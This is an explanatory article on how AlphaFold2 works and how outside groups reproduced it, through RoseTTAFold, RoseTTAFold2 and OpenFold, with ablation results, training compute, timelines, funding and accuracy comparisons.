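FAPE = average over k and i of min ( | x_i(k) − x_i^true(k) | , 10 Å )

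Here x_i(k) is the position of atom i relative to the position and orientation of residue k. The program lines up the predicted and true structures on residue k, records how far off every atom is, and repeats this for every residue. The 10 Å cap prevents a few badly misplaced parts from dominating. Unlike a comparison of distances between atoms, this measure penalises mirror images, because they put atoms on the wrong side of each residue.

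Finally, AlphaFold2 feeds its results back to the start, in a step DeepMind calls recycling. The pair table, the first row of the alignment table and the predicted structure become additional inputs, and the same network runs again, normally three more times, for a total of 192 passes through an Evoformer block. Recycling adds little to the training time, because the program computes parameter adjustments only for the last run.

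To see how the predicted structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained separate structure modules to produce a structure after each of the 192 steps. For a bacterial transport protein with thousands of known relatives, the network found the right fold within the first few steps. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein with very few known relatives, it rearranged parts of the structure many times and needed nearly all the steps.

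### Two further sources of training signal

The PDB is small by the standards of deep learning, and DeepMind found two ways to get more out of the sequence databases. In the first, the training program hides or alters some letters in the alignment, and the network has to restore them while also predicting the structure. Information about which positions vary together helps restore a hidden amino acid, so the network learns to detect coevolution without the explicit formula that Marks's and Baker's groups had to specify.

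The second was self-distillation, in which a new network learns from its predecessor's predictions. The first network made these predictions from full alignments, and DeepMind kept the confident ones. The new network started from random parameters and saw only fragments of the proteins, with thinned-out alignments. One reason this works is that the new network has to reach the same structures from less evidence.

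Both this step and the final choice of structures depend on AlphaFold2's estimates of its own accuracy. At CASP14 the team ran five differently trained networks on each target and ranked the resulting structures by estimated accuracy. The top-ranked structures averaged 88.0 GDT_TS, compared with 87.3 for all five and 88.8 if the ranking had been perfect. The networks were so similar that a group with only one of them would have lost less than a point.

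### What the ablations show

Jumper and colleagues trained reduced versions of the network and tested them on 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 newer PDB chains without good templates. The paper plots the losses in accuracy and gives exact values only for changes to the sequence databases, which the team tested without retraining. The table combines these results with others from DeepMind's two papers and with AlQuraishi's reading of the charts.

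| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove one of two large sequence databases | 0.4 or 0.7 points of GDT_TS lower |
| Remove both databases | 6.1 points lower |
| Remove invariant point attention | Almost none |
| Remove invariant point attention and recycling | Large loss |
| Keep only one of the two kinds of triangle update | Still high, but lower than with both |
| Remove the hidden-letter task | Substantial loss for proteins with few known relatives |
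| Remove self-distillation | Considerable loss |
| Skip the eightfold repetition used at CASP14 | Very little or none |

Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced invariant point attention with a much simpler step that reads each residue's position directly from the first row of the alignment table. This surprised specialists, and AlQuraishi called it shocking, given how much work had gone into the component. DeepMind had mentioned a component of this kind at the CASP14 conference, and many outsiders had thought it was the most important part of the system. It matters only when recycling is also removed. A likely explanation is that both allow the network to correct a rough structure, and either one is nearly enough.

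Commentators disagree about how much recycling matters on its own. AlQuraishi wrote that removing it does almost no harm as long as invariant point attention remains, but a reader of his post objected that the chart shows a clear drop. *Inside AlphaFold2* also ranks recycling as more important than invariant point attention. The reader is probably right, since Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes "markedly" to accuracy. Nobody disputes that removing both does far more damage than removing invariant point attention alone.

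Like the two sequence databases, these components can substitute for each other. AlphaFold2 seems to have a good deal of redundancy, and its accuracy does not depend on one decisive idea. AlQuraishi compares its contents to six or seven solid machine-learning papers, fitted together unusually well. This redundancy helps anyone trying to rebuild the system, because a team that guessed wrong about invariant point attention, or replaced it with something cruder, could still come close. But it also means that an academic group could not have closed the gap by stumbling on a single trick.

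This argument is limited because the ablations do not show how much each part would have added to trRosetta, and nobody ran that experiment. An idea that looks dispensable in the finished network may have been responsible for the project's early progress.

### The final training run

DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on 128 cores of TPU v3, its parent company's processor for neural networks. The first phase took about a week and used about 10 million examples. This was far more than the number of structures in the PDB, so the network trained on the same proteins many times, in different fragments. A second phase of about four days used longer fragments and larger alignments. The two phases used roughly 34,000 core-hours in total.

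That figure covers one complete training run. Self-distillation also requires an earlier network to make the predictions. If that network was trained on the same schedule, the total would be about 68,000 core-hours. Producing the five final models and the predictions for about 356,000 sequences took additional computing time. The first AlphaFold's distance networks took about 3,800 GPU-hours, but TPU cores and GPUs differ in speed, so the two totals show the increase only roughly.

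Training would have taken much more computing if DeepMind had not cropped proteins to stretches of 256 residues in the first phase and 384 in the second. The computing needed for the triangle updates grows with the cube of the length, so a stretch eight times as long needs about 512 times as much. AlphaFold2 can predict the structures of chains of more than 2,000 residues, though it was not obvious that a network trained on such fragments would work on whole proteins.

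Running the trained system takes little compute. Predicting the structure of a 384-residue protein takes about a minute per model on one V100, a common data-centre GPU, plus the time for the database searches. At CASP14 it took roughly eight times as long because DeepMind ran the network repeatedly with different samples of the alignment. DeepMind later found that this repetition made almost no difference.

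The training program picked examples from large protein families in the PDB less often, so that the archive's many near-copies would not crowd out rarer shapes.

### The team and the time it took

The main paper has 34 authors, all from DeepMind except Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, a specialist in searching sequence databases. In the paper on CASP14, Jumper and colleagues list nineteen people as equal contributors. They thank nineteen others for contributions, one for help with datasets and two for help managing the project. Together, the two papers name 56 people, though many probably worked on AlphaFold2 only briefly.

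The team also managed its code more like a software company than a typical university laboratory. It had automatic tests for individual components and tested the whole system daily to catch any change that had made the predictions worse.

Neither paper says when work on the new design began. The prediction seasons of CASP13 and CASP14 both started in May, two years apart, and DeepMind was still developing the original AlphaFold during part of the CASP13 season. Most of the work on AlphaFold2 therefore probably took place within those two years. If all nineteen equal contributors had worked on it full time for both years, they would have put in 38 person-years. The true total could be lower, because some of them may have joined late, or higher, because this estimate leaves out all other contributors.

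DeepMind has not published how much computing or staff time its failed experiments took, and only a few details of those experiments are known. The developers first built the multiplicative triangle update as a replacement for triangle attention that needed less computing, then found that the two worked best together. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper before publication, read a draft that described training on two separate pieces of a protein stitched together. The final version left this method out because the CASP14 system had not used it. DeepMind must have tried many variants of a system with this many interlocking parts, and each variant needed at least a partial training run. The 34,000 core-hours cover only the training of AlphaFold2 once its design was known, and finding that design took more computing by an unknown factor.

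## RoseTTAFold, built from a conference talk

After CASP14, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, a system like AlphaFold2, without DeepMind's code or a full account of its method. RoseTTAFold was much more accurate than trRosetta but did not match AlphaFold2. It is good evidence of how far outsiders could get from a partial description.

### What DeepMind disclosed, and when

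DeepMind explained AlphaFold2 in a talk of about 30 minutes at the CASP14 conference in December 2020. It had also submitted a short abstract and published a diagram of the system with its press release. Carlos Outeiral, who wrote *AlphaFold 2 is here*, recalls that the diagram circulated widely but that even deep learning experts could only make educated guesses from it. After the conference, DeepMind gave no indication of when other scientists could use the system.

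Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in Baker's laboratory, led the work on RoseTTAFold. In Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*, she says of DeepMind's announcement, "It felt like I just lost my job." Baker openly credited DeepMind, saying in GeekWire, "Our work is really based on their advances."

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five design features that DeepMind had described at the conference:

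1. The network takes in the sequence alignment itself instead of coevolution statistics computed from it.
2. Attention replaces the image-style filters of earlier networks.
3. One track of the network processes the alignment, another processes the table of residue pairs, and the two repeatedly exchange information.
4. A further component, which the group understood to be an "SE(3)-equivariant Transformer", refines the coordinates of the atoms.
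5. Training is end to end, from the alignment to the final coordinates.

The list doesn't include triangle updates, the frame-aligned point error or self-distillation. It also doesn't give layer sizes or specify how the tracks exchange information. Baek's group therefore tried many ways of passing information between parts of the network.

The main dates in 2020 and 2021 were these:

| Date | Event |
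|---|---|
| December 2020 | DeepMind's talk at CASP14 |
| 11 May 2021 | DeepMind submits its AlphaFold2 paper to *Nature* |
| 15 May 2021 | RoseTTAFold enters the weekly CAMEO test |
| 7 June 2021 | Baker's group submits its paper to *Science* |
| 15 June 2021 | RoseTTAFold preprint appears, along with a public server |
| 15 July 2021 | Both papers appear online, and both systems' code is public |
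| About a week later | DeepMind publishes predictions for human proteins and those of 20 other organisms |

The group had a working version in CAMEO about five and a half months after the talk. The usual figure of seven months also includes writing the paper and most of the time it took to publish. In the month between the preprint and DeepMind's release, RoseTTAFold was probably the most accurate predictor that scientists outside DeepMind could use. The Institute for Protein Design (2021), which Baker directs, reported that users submitted more than 4,500 proteins to the server that month.

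The RoseTTAFold paper has 32 authors, but its statement of contributions credits only six with developing the network. Two of the six, Ivan Anishchenko and Sergey Ovchinnikov, had also worked on trRosetta. If all six had worked on nothing else from the talk to the preprint, they would have put in a little over three person-years. The same kind of rough estimate for AlphaFold2 gave 38 person-years.

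### Three tracks instead of two

Baek and colleagues first built a two-track network, with one track for the alignment and one for the residue pairs. It was considerably more accurate than trRosetta on the CASP14 proteins. They then added a third track, which holds three-dimensional coordinates for the protein's backbone. The network updates all three tracks together, and each influences the others.

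If the current coordinates place two distant stretches of the chain side by side, the pair track can raise its estimate that residues in one touch residues in the other. The alignment track can then give more weight to correlated mutations at those positions, and if there are any, the two stretches move closer together in the coordinates. A two-track network can make this kind of inference only through its table of pairs, which does not have to correspond to any possible three-dimensional shape.

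For the coordinates, the group used the SE(3)-Transformer, a published design from 2020. SE(3) is the mathematical name for the set of all rotations and shifts in three-dimensional space. A network f that turns one set of coordinates x into another is equivariant if

f(R·x + t) = R·f(x) + t

for every rotation R and every shift t. In words, if someone turns the input protein by 90 degrees, the output turns by 90 degrees and is otherwise unchanged. The network does not have to learn this from examples.

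DeepMind's own solution, invariant point attention, turned out to be simpler than the SE(3)-Transformer. Outeiral notes in *AlphaFold 2 is here* that most groups had been experimenting with the latter. So Baker's group had guessed wrong about this component but still built a good predictor. That fits DeepMind's ablations, in which removing invariant point attention made almost no difference as long as recycling remained.

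The two systems compare as follows:

| | AlphaFold2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Alignment and pairs | Alignment, pairs and coordinates |
| Handling of coordinates | Invariant point attention, after the main network | SE(3)-Transformer, within the main network and at the end |
| Sequences used | About 512 in full, some 5,000 more with less computation | The top 1,000 |
| Training fragments | One stretch of 256 residues, later 384 | Two separate stretches, 260 residues in total |
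| Reuse of the predicted structure | Recycling, normally three times | None in the standard version |
| Output | All atoms | Backbone only, or all atoms with the help of Rosetta |

Baek and colleagues describe the third track as RoseTTAFold's main difference from AlphaFold2, because AlphaFold2 works on coordinates only after it has finished processing the alignment and the residue pairs. This was a fair reading of what DeepMind had disclosed, but it leaves out recycling. Recycling gives AlphaFold2's main network three-dimensional information from the second run onwards, so the two designs were more similar than the group could have known.

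The best evidence for the third track comes from comparing the project's own networks. The three-track networks were more accurate than the two-track network, although both had the same training set and similar attention in the first two tracks. This shows that coordinates helped a network without recycling, but not that AlphaFold2 would have gained from a third track.

### Making the network fit on a graphics card

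Baker's group trained RoseTTAFold on crops of 260 residues because large proteins did not fit in GPU memory. During training, a GPU has to hold the network's intermediate results, which grow quickly with the length of the protein. The pair table has a cell for every pair of residues, so it has 67,600 cells for 260 residues and a million for 1,000.

Each crop consisted of two stretches from different parts of the same protein. A single stretch of 260 residues can't include both residue 50 and residue 400, even if they touch in the folded structure. With two stretches, the network can learn about such pairs. DeepMind had also tried this, but it isn't on the list of features from the talk, so Baker's group probably came up with the idea independently.

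The group also used crops for prediction, running the network on many crops of a protein and averaging the results for each residue and each pair. This began as a way to save memory, but Baek and colleagues found that it gave more accurate structures than predicting the whole protein at once. The network could process only the top 1,000 sequences of an alignment, and a large alignment may have more than 10,000. They suspected that cropping helped by letting the program choose the most relevant sequences for each region.

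They also tested a more direct remedy: the network processes up to 100 sequences fully and draws on thousands of others through a form of attention that needs less computation. The early results were promising. AlphaFold2 already divided its sequences in much the same way, but Baker's group could not have read about that before July.

Training on cropped sequences had also taught the network to handle two stretches with a gap between them, so the group reasoned that it might handle two separate proteins. Although it had never trained on complexes, which are assemblies of several protein chains, it predicted structures with a TM-score above 0.8 for many known complexes of two or three chains. The usual approach was to predict each protein alone and then fit the rigid shapes together, whereas RoseTTAFold could predict the chains together.

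### Two ways to a final structure

RoseTTAFold came in two versions that differ in how they turn the network's averaged results into a structure. One passes the predicted distances and orientations to PyRosetta, a programming interface to Baker's Rosetta software, which folds the protein much as in trRosetta. The other feeds the averaged results into a final SE(3)-equivariant layer, which outputs the backbone coordinates directly. Only the second version is end to end in the sense DeepMind used in its talk.

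For a protein of fewer than 400 residues, the end-to-end version took about ten minutes on an RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card. The PyRosetta version took five minutes on the same card, then an hour on 15 CPU cores. Both times exclude the database searches, which took about an hour and a half. For longer proteins, the PyRosetta version could run on a card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while the end-to-end version needed 24.

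The PyRosetta version was more accurate. Baek and colleagues thought the end-to-end version lagged because memory limits had kept them from fully training it and because it did not account for side chains. They expected it to catch up eventually. At the time, though, the best academic alternative to AlphaFold2 still relied on software that the laboratory had developed long before deep learning. As with trRosetta, a group without a mature folding program would have found the task harder.

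### How accurate it was

On the CASP14 proteins, the PyRosetta version of RoseTTAFold had the highest average TM-score after AlphaFold2. The end-to-end version came next, followed by the two-track network and then the two trRosetta-based entries that Baker's group had submitted to CASP14. In the final version of their paper, Baek and colleagues chart these averages with 95% confidence intervals and describe the advantage over the earlier entries as clear.

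Baker's group ran RoseTTAFold months after CASP14 had ended, whereas AlphaFold2 and trRosetta had made their predictions before the structures were public. If the group also used the CASP14 proteins to choose among its many designs, RoseTTAFold's scores would be somewhat too favourable. But RoseTTAFold ran without human help, while its strongest trRosetta-based competitor had some.

RoseTTAFold was probably much less accurate than AlphaFold2 in atomic detail. RoseTTAFold estimates its own accuracy, and Baek and colleagues found that on CASP14 targets, an estimated lDDT above 0.8 corresponded to an average error of 2.6 Å in the positions of the alpha carbons. AlphaFold2's median error over all targets was 0.96 Å. The comparison favors AlphaFold2 in two ways, since averages are more sensitive to bad cases than medians and DeepMind's figure excludes the worst-placed 5% of residues. But the RoseTTAFold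 figure covers only high-confidence predictions.

RoseTTAFold also did better than every other server in a blind test run by CAMEO, which released 69 targets of medium or high difficulty between 15 May and 19 June 2021. The other servers included Robetta, the public server from Baker's own laboratory, and SWISS-MODEL, a widely used program that builds models from templates. AlphaFold2 did not take part, so the comparison between it and RoseTTAFold is based only on CASP14.

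Crystallography provided another test on unknown structures. An X-ray detector records how strongly a crystal scatters the beam in each direction, but not the phases of the scattered waves, which are also needed to locate the atoms. In molecular replacement, researchers calculate approximate phases from a model of the protein. This works only if the model is already quite accurate.

Baek and colleagues tested RoseTTAFold on four sets of X-ray data that other researchers had been unable to solve with models from the PDB. The proteins were a cattle enzyme, a bacterial enzyme, a bacterial surface-layer protein and a secreted fungal protein. RoseTTAFold's models led to a solution in all four cases, and trRosetta's in none. For one part of the surface-layer protein, 95 alpha carbons of the RoseTTAFold model lay within 3 Å of their true positions, with a typical error of 0.98 Å. The closest template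 had 54 such atoms, with a typical error of 1.69 Å.

Four proteins are a small sample, but they show that the improvement over trRosetta mattered in practice. AlphaFold2 had passed a similar test with Lupas's membrane receptor.

RoseTTAFold also depended less than trRosetta on having many related sequences, another property it shared with AlphaFold2. Because it needed little computation, the group could apply it to large sets of proteins. They used it to predict the structures of 693 domains of human proteins with no close relative of known structure, many of them linked to disease. More than a third of the predictions had high confidence scores.

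### Why a gap remained

In their preprint, Baek and colleagues offered two possible reasons for AlphaFold2's lead: limited hardware had restricted the size of the networks they could try, and DeepMind used more computing for each prediction. The journal version added that DeepMind might have used a better architecture or a better measure of error during training.

The amount of computing per prediction was probably not the main reason. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days to predict one structure, whereas RoseTTAFold made each prediction in a single pass. But AlphaFold2 was almost as accurate without the repetition DeepMind had used at CASP14, and a single run needs little computing. AlQuraishi suggests in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that prediction had seemed to need so much computing compared with training because AlphaFold2 trains on short crops but predicts whole proteins.

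Recycling is an exception, since it does make good use of additional computing. Baker's group tried something similar by feeding predicted structures back into RoseTTAFold as templates and varying the sequences in the alignment. Some of the resulting structures were better than the originals, but the group could not reliably identify them from RoseTTAFold's accuracy estimates. AlphaFold2 also recycles during training, so it learns to improve its earlier predictions. RoseTTAFold was not trained this way, which may explain why the additional runs helped it so little.

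Specialists disagreed about how much DeepMind had held back. Outeiral was disappointed by the AlphaFold2 paper because he thought its ideas matched what DeepMind had disclosed at CASP14. Georgy Derevyanko, who led another attempt to rebuild the system, had described its main elements to him soon after the conference. Outeiral concluded that engineering and computing power had made the difference. AlQuraishi was more impressed after reading the paper than before, and found many new ideas in it that had nothing to do with engineering or computing power.

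RoseTTAFold supports a position between these two. The ideas disclosed in the talk were enough for a large improvement over trRosetta, so the talk had conveyed a good part of what mattered. They were not enough to match AlphaFold2's accuracy, at least for a small group in half a year. Baker's group lacked both DeepMind's hardware and its undisclosed methods, so RoseTTAFold alone can't show which lack explains more of the gap.

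### Who paid for it

RoseTTAFold was an academic project, but public research grants paid for only part of it. Baek and colleagues thank Microsoft for funding and for "generous gifts" of expertise and computing time on Azure, its cloud service. Their other supporters included Open Philanthropy, the Washington Research Foundation, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, whose fortune comes from Google.

According to the funding statement, Baek had support from Microsoft and the Washington Research Foundation, and Frank DiMaio, who designed the research with her and Baker, had support from the Schmidts. Among the six who developed the network, the statement lists government grants only for Anishchenko and Ovchinnikov. It does not give the value of the computing time Microsoft donated, so the project's total cost is unknown. The group had fewer resources than DeepMind but more than a typical university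 laboratory.

### Did RoseTTAFold force DeepMind to release its code?

The AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold papers came out on the same day, a month after the RoseTTAFold preprint, and some people concluded that DeepMind had made its code public because of RoseTTAFold. Outeiral suggested this in the first version of *AlphaFold 2 is here*. He later withdrew it because a source he considered reputable told him that the manuscript DeepMind submitted on 11 May already promised open code. The submission came four days before RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO and five weeks before the preprint.

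AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the manuscript, likewise writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that DeepMind planned an open release well before the RoseTTAFold preprint. Outeiral doesn't name his source, who could be AlQuraishi, so the two accounts may not be independent. But a reviewer would have known what the manuscript promised, and there is little evidence for the claim about pressure beyond the shared date.

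A weaker version of the claim is harder to rule out. DeepMind must have expected other groups to try to rebuild AlphaFold2 after the talk, which may have made secrecy seem less worthwhile. RoseTTAFold may also have affected when DeepMind published. *Nature* put the AlphaFold2 paper online before editing it, which suggests some hurry, though it might have done this anyway for such an important paper.

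There is better evidence that DeepMind influenced Baker's group. The preprint by Baek and colleagues opens with the doubts after CASP14 about "if and when the method would become available to the scientific community". The journal version drops this phrase and says only that scientists were eager for more detail. DeepMind's silence was one reason the group built RoseTTAFold. If DeepMind had released its code in December 2020, Baker's group might well have used it, and there would be less evidence of what academics could do without it.

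### RoseTTAFold2

Baker's group had wanted a better predictor partly for protein design, the invention of proteins that do not exist in nature. Having its own network that it could retrain was valuable in itself for this work. *RFdiffusion Manuscript* (2022) describes how the group adapted RoseTTAFold to turn random noise step by step into the structure of a new protein. The new method could produce many different designs by starting from different noise each time, whereas an earlier design method based on RoseTTAFold always gave the same answer for the same input.

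The group also returned to structure prediction. By 30 May 2023, when a user of the Rosetta@home forum quoted its abstract in *RosettaFold 2 released* (2023), it had completed RoseTTAFold2, which combines features of RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold2. SBGrid's *RoseTTAFold2*, an entry in a catalogue of software for structural biology, lists three things that the new system took from DeepMind:

- the frame-aligned point error
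- recycling during training
- a set of AlphaFold2's predictions as additional training examples

RoseTTAFold2 extended the three-track design over the full network. Its developers reported that it was as accurate as AlphaFold2 on single proteins without using invariant point attention or triangle attention. They therefore considered neither component essential for high accuracy. DeepMind's ablations had suggested the same, but RoseTTAFold2 is stronger evidence because a different group reached the same accuracy with a network that differed in many other respects.

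RoseTTAFold2 is weaker evidence that academics could have reached AlphaFold2's accuracy independently. It came out almost two years after DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code, and its training data included AlphaFold2's predictions. A network trained on another network's predictions can gain some of that network's accuracy without using the same components. Invariant point attention and triangle attention may therefore have contributed to RoseTTAFold2 indirectly, through the predicted structures in its training set.

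The group might have managed without those structures by using self-distillation, as DeepMind had, to train on RoseTTAFold's own predictions. The training examples would have been less accurate at first, and the final result might have been worse. Training a version of RoseTTAFold2 only on the PDB and its own predictions would show how much of its accuracy came from DeepMind's data rather than its design.

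## OpenFold, a full retraining from the published method

Baker's group had to guess at much of AlphaFold2's design. DeepMind published the design and the trained network in July 2021, but other researchers still lacked the means to train the network themselves. In June 2022, Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University and several partners released OpenFold, a deliberately close copy of AlphaFold2 that anyone can train.

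### What DeepMind left out

DeepMind released more than is usual in the field. *Nature* published the paper with a 61-page supplement. The supplement contains the full details of the architecture and training, according to *Publications, GitHub code and database*, a page by the Belgian research institute VIB. DeepMind also released the trained parameters and the program that runs the network. The protein sequences and structures were already public.

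*OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) identifies two omissions, the training code and the alignments DeepMind had trained the network on. The supplement describes the training procedure, so a competent group could write its own code. Recreating the alignments requires a great deal of computation, because a sensitive search for one protein's relatives can take several hours and training needs alignments for hundreds of thousands of proteins. The best-known public collection, ProteinNet, which AlQuraishi had built, covered about 100,000 structures released before May 2016.

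Without a way to train AlphaFold2, scientists could use it but not change it much, because the released parameters fit only one network. Anyone who adds a layer or a new kind of input, such as a drug molecule, has to train new parameters.

Only DeepMind could retrain AlphaFold2, which limited what other researchers could do with protein complexes. In 2021 Minkyung Baek, who had led the work on RoseTTAFold, pointed out on Twitter that AlphaFold2 could predict two different proteins bound together if the user left a large enough gap in the residue numbering between them. This worked fairly well, but DeepMind was able to retrain the network on complexes, and in October 2021 it released the more accurate AlphaFold-Multimer. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre- and Post-AlphaFold Era*, an evaluation of methods for predicting complexes, notes that the first version of AlphaFold-Multimer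 often produced clashing atoms and unrealistic structures. Users had to wait six months for DeepMind's improved version.

Companies had a further problem. Until January 2022, according to OpenFold's documentation, DeepMind's licence ruled out commercial use of the parameters.

### Rebuilding the training data

AlQuraishi's group computed the missing alignments and released them as OpenProteinSet (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, *OpenProteinSet*, 2023). The group made three alignments from different databases for each of about 140,000 distinct protein chains in the PDB, using the same search programs as DeepMind.

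The self-distillation set was harder to rebuild, because its proteins should differ from one another as much as possible. The group started from Uniclust30, a public database that sorts known protein sequences into clusters of relatives. Searching every cluster against all the others produced about 16 million alignments, which the group then thinned out in three steps:

1. Find the protein that turns up in the most other alignments and remove its own alignment. Repeat until every remaining protein appears only in its own.
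2. Remove proteins shorter than 200 or longer than 1,024 residues.
3. Remove alignments with fewer than 200 sequences.

This left 270,262 proteins, about a quarter fewer than the 355,993 DeepMind got from the same database. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that they carried out the first step differently, because the AlphaFold2 paper describes it somewhat ambiguously. The final accuracy suggests that the smaller set did little harm.

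The alignments took more than four million hours of computing, or over 450 years on a single processor. Most of this was probably ordinary processor time, which is much cheaper than GPU time. The Flatiron Institute, a private research institute in New York, provided the computing time.

DeepMind had trained a preliminary network to predict structures for the distilled proteins. To avoid that expense, AlQuraishi's group predicted them with AlphaFold2's released parameters. About three-quarters of OpenFold's training examples therefore came from AlphaFold2's predictions, so OpenFold was partly distilled from the system it was meant to reproduce.

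OpenFold probably did not depend on those predictions as heavily as the proportion suggests. AlQuraishi's group also trained fifteen networks on PDB structures alone, for 10,000 steps each, compared with more than 75,000 in the full run. These networks averaged 0.866 lDDT-Cα on recent proteins from CAMEO, with a lowest score of 0.848, while the fully trained OpenFold scored 0.907 on the same proteins. Jumper and colleagues likewise report that AlphaFold2's architecture reaches high accuracy with PDB data alone. The group could therefore have trained a decent preliminary network of its own and continued from there, though this would have required another long run. It did not test whether the final network would have been equally good.

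### Copying the network

The group rewrote AlphaFold2 in PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, whereas DeepMind had used Google's JAX. The copy is exact enough that each program can run with the other's parameters. The developers checked the copy by running parts of both programs on the same inputs. For most parts, they aimed for outputs that differed by no more than 0.0001 at any point.

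The developers state in OpenFold's user guide that they followed DeepMind's code where it disagreed with the paper. They left out only the repetition DeepMind had used at CASP14, which had hardly helped.

Memory was the main engineering problem. AlphaFold2 has only about 93 million parameters, but its intermediate results are very large. In the second phase of training, when the protein fragments are longest, a single table of numbers can take up 12 gigabytes, and each A100 GPU the group used had only 40. An early version of OpenFold regularly ran out of memory when as little as 40% was in use, because PyTorch left the free space in scattered pieces. The developers wrote custom GPU code for the attention steps, which cut the peak memory use of those steps to a fifth of what standard PyTorch code needed.

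OpenFold makes predictions three to four times faster than AlphaFold2 on the same GPU. It can also process proteins and complexes of more than 4,000 residues on a single GPU, while AlphaFold2 fails beyond about 2,500. Researchers outside DeepMind clearly had the engineering skill to make these improvements, at least once they had a working program to start from.

### Cost, dates and contributors

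The full training took about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 A100s, or about 47 days if all of them ran without interruption. DeepMind had trained on batches of 128 proteins, one per processor core. With 44 GPUs, the OpenFold group processed three sets of 44 proteins before each parameter update, for batches of 132.

| | AlphaFold2 | OpenFold |
|---|---|---|
| Latest PDB structures in training | April 2018 | December 2021 |
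| Distilled proteins | 355,993 | 270,262 |
| Source of their structures | DeepMind's preliminary network | AlphaFold2 |
| Processors | 128 TPU v3 cores | 44 A100 GPUs |
| Duration of the main run | About 11 days | About 47 days |
| Processor-hours (not directly comparable) | About 34,000 | About 50,000 |

AlQuraishi's group opened its public code repository on 14 September 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The group probably released the first version of the code on 12 November, the date given in the Zenodo software archive's entry for OpenFold (2021). That version still lacked some training features, including support for the distillation set. The group announced the trained parameters and the alignments on 22 June 2022, just over eleven months after DeepMind's release. Ahdritz and colleagues posted a preprint on 22 November 2022, and *Nature Methods* published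 the paper on 14 May 2024.

The group downloaded the sequence databases between 19 December 2021 and 14 January 2022. Its 47-day run finished by 22 June, so it must have begun by early May. Computing the alignments probably filled much of the roughly four months in between, which helps explain why OpenFold took longer than RoseTTAFold's five and a half months. A faithful copy needs the same kind of data and the same long training as the original, while Baker's group could train on whatever data it had and stop when the result was good.

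OpenFold was only partly a university project. The 2024 paper has 34 authors, as many as DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2. They include researchers from Columbia and Harvard, seven people from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and employees of Genentech and three smaller biotechnology companies, Arzeda, Cyrus Biotechnology and Outpace Bio. AlQuraishi's laboratory, Genentech's Prescient Design unit and the three smaller companies founded the OpenFold consortium in June 2022. Lucas Nivon, the head of Cyrus, said at the launch that the training code would let others train specialised models for drug discovery, which is presumably why the companies took part.

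Volunteers contributed too. Members of EleutherAI, a group that grew out of an online community of AI researchers, were among the authors. OpenFold's *Releases*, the project's change log, lists fourteen first-time contributors to the version that accompanied the preprint. Some worked for the partners, and others sent in corrections.

The computing time for the experiments came from the Flatiron Institute, NVIDIA, Stability AI, the volunteer network OpenBioML and the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Several US government agencies and the Simons Foundation funded individual researchers. As with RoseTTAFold, the academics relied on both donated hardware and research grants.

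### How closely it matched AlphaFold2

Ahdritz and colleagues compared OpenFold with AlphaFold2 on nearly 200 CAMEO proteins from the three months up to 16 January 2022, and report a mean lDDT-Cα of 0.911 for OpenFold and 0.913 for AlphaFold2. At the launch of the OpenFold consortium, its co-founder Yih-En Andrew Ban of Arzeda had said that OpenFold was more accurate than AlphaFold2 on average. The published figures do not support this, but the difference is negligible.

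OpenFold had seen PDB structures up to December 2021, so the CAMEO test period overlaps with its training period. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the test proteins as unseen, but a test on later structures is cleaner. CASP15 provided one in 2022. The group ran both systems on 90 CASP15 domains after the event:

| | Mean GDT_TS | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 74.6 | 69.7–79.2 |
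| OpenFold | 73.8 | 68.6–78.8 |

OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold2 on exactly half of the 90 domains. A difference of 0.8 points on that many domains is too small to tell the two systems apart. The test is not a perfect measure of how well OpenFold copied AlphaFold2, because OpenFold had more than three additional years of PDB structures and fewer distilled proteins. These differences may have partly cancelled each other out.

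The group also found mistakes in its training run. For the whole first phase, a bug removed the templates from all distilled proteins, so OpenFold saw templates only for the quarter of its examples that came from the PDB. As a result, it uses templates less effectively than AlphaFold2, and there is evidence that it ignores their amino acid sequences. The group also limited the size of parameter adjustments for each batch, whereas DeepMind limited it for each protein, and this probably reduced accuracy slightly. Ahdritz and colleagues left both errors in place because another full training run would have been too expensive. OpenFold still matched AlphaFold2, which is consistent with DeepMind's ablations, in which the system tolerated the loss of many individual parts.

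### Why some training runs got stuck

In most of OpenFold's training runs, after a few thousand steps, accuracy on the CAMEO proteins rose quickly to about 0.83 lDDT-Cα and then increased slowly. In others, it stalled between 0.30 and 0.35, not far above the score of an entirely wrong fold. If the developers let such a run continue for more than 10,000 steps, accuracy would suddenly jump above 0.8 and training would carry on normally. Outside users of the code saw the same thing.

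The group traced the problem to the 10 Å cap in the frame-aligned point error, AlphaFold2's measure of how wrong a structure is. Training adjusts each parameter according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. When an atom is more than 10 Å out of place, as most are early in training, its capped error stays at 10 Å whether it moves slightly closer or farther away, so the network learns nothing from it.

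DeepMind's procedure lifted the cap for some of the training, but it did so for whole batches. Each batch had a 90% chance of having the cap applied to all its proteins. The new procedure makes the choice separately for each protein, still with a 90% chance. In a batch of 128, about thirteen proteins then have no cap on average, and the chance that all 128 have one is

0.9¹²⁸ ≈ 0.0000014

or about one in 700,000. Almost every batch now contains proteins from which the network can learn even when its predictions are badly wrong.

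Of five runs with DeepMind's procedure, two improved quickly, two improved late and one never improved. All fifteen runs with the new procedure improved quickly, and they reached high accuracy about 30% sooner. A network the group trained to completion with the new procedure scored 0.902, almost the same as the original OpenFold. The modification is credited in the change log to the user "ar-nowaczynski", almost certainly Arkadiusz Nowaczynski of NVIDIA, one of the paper's authors.

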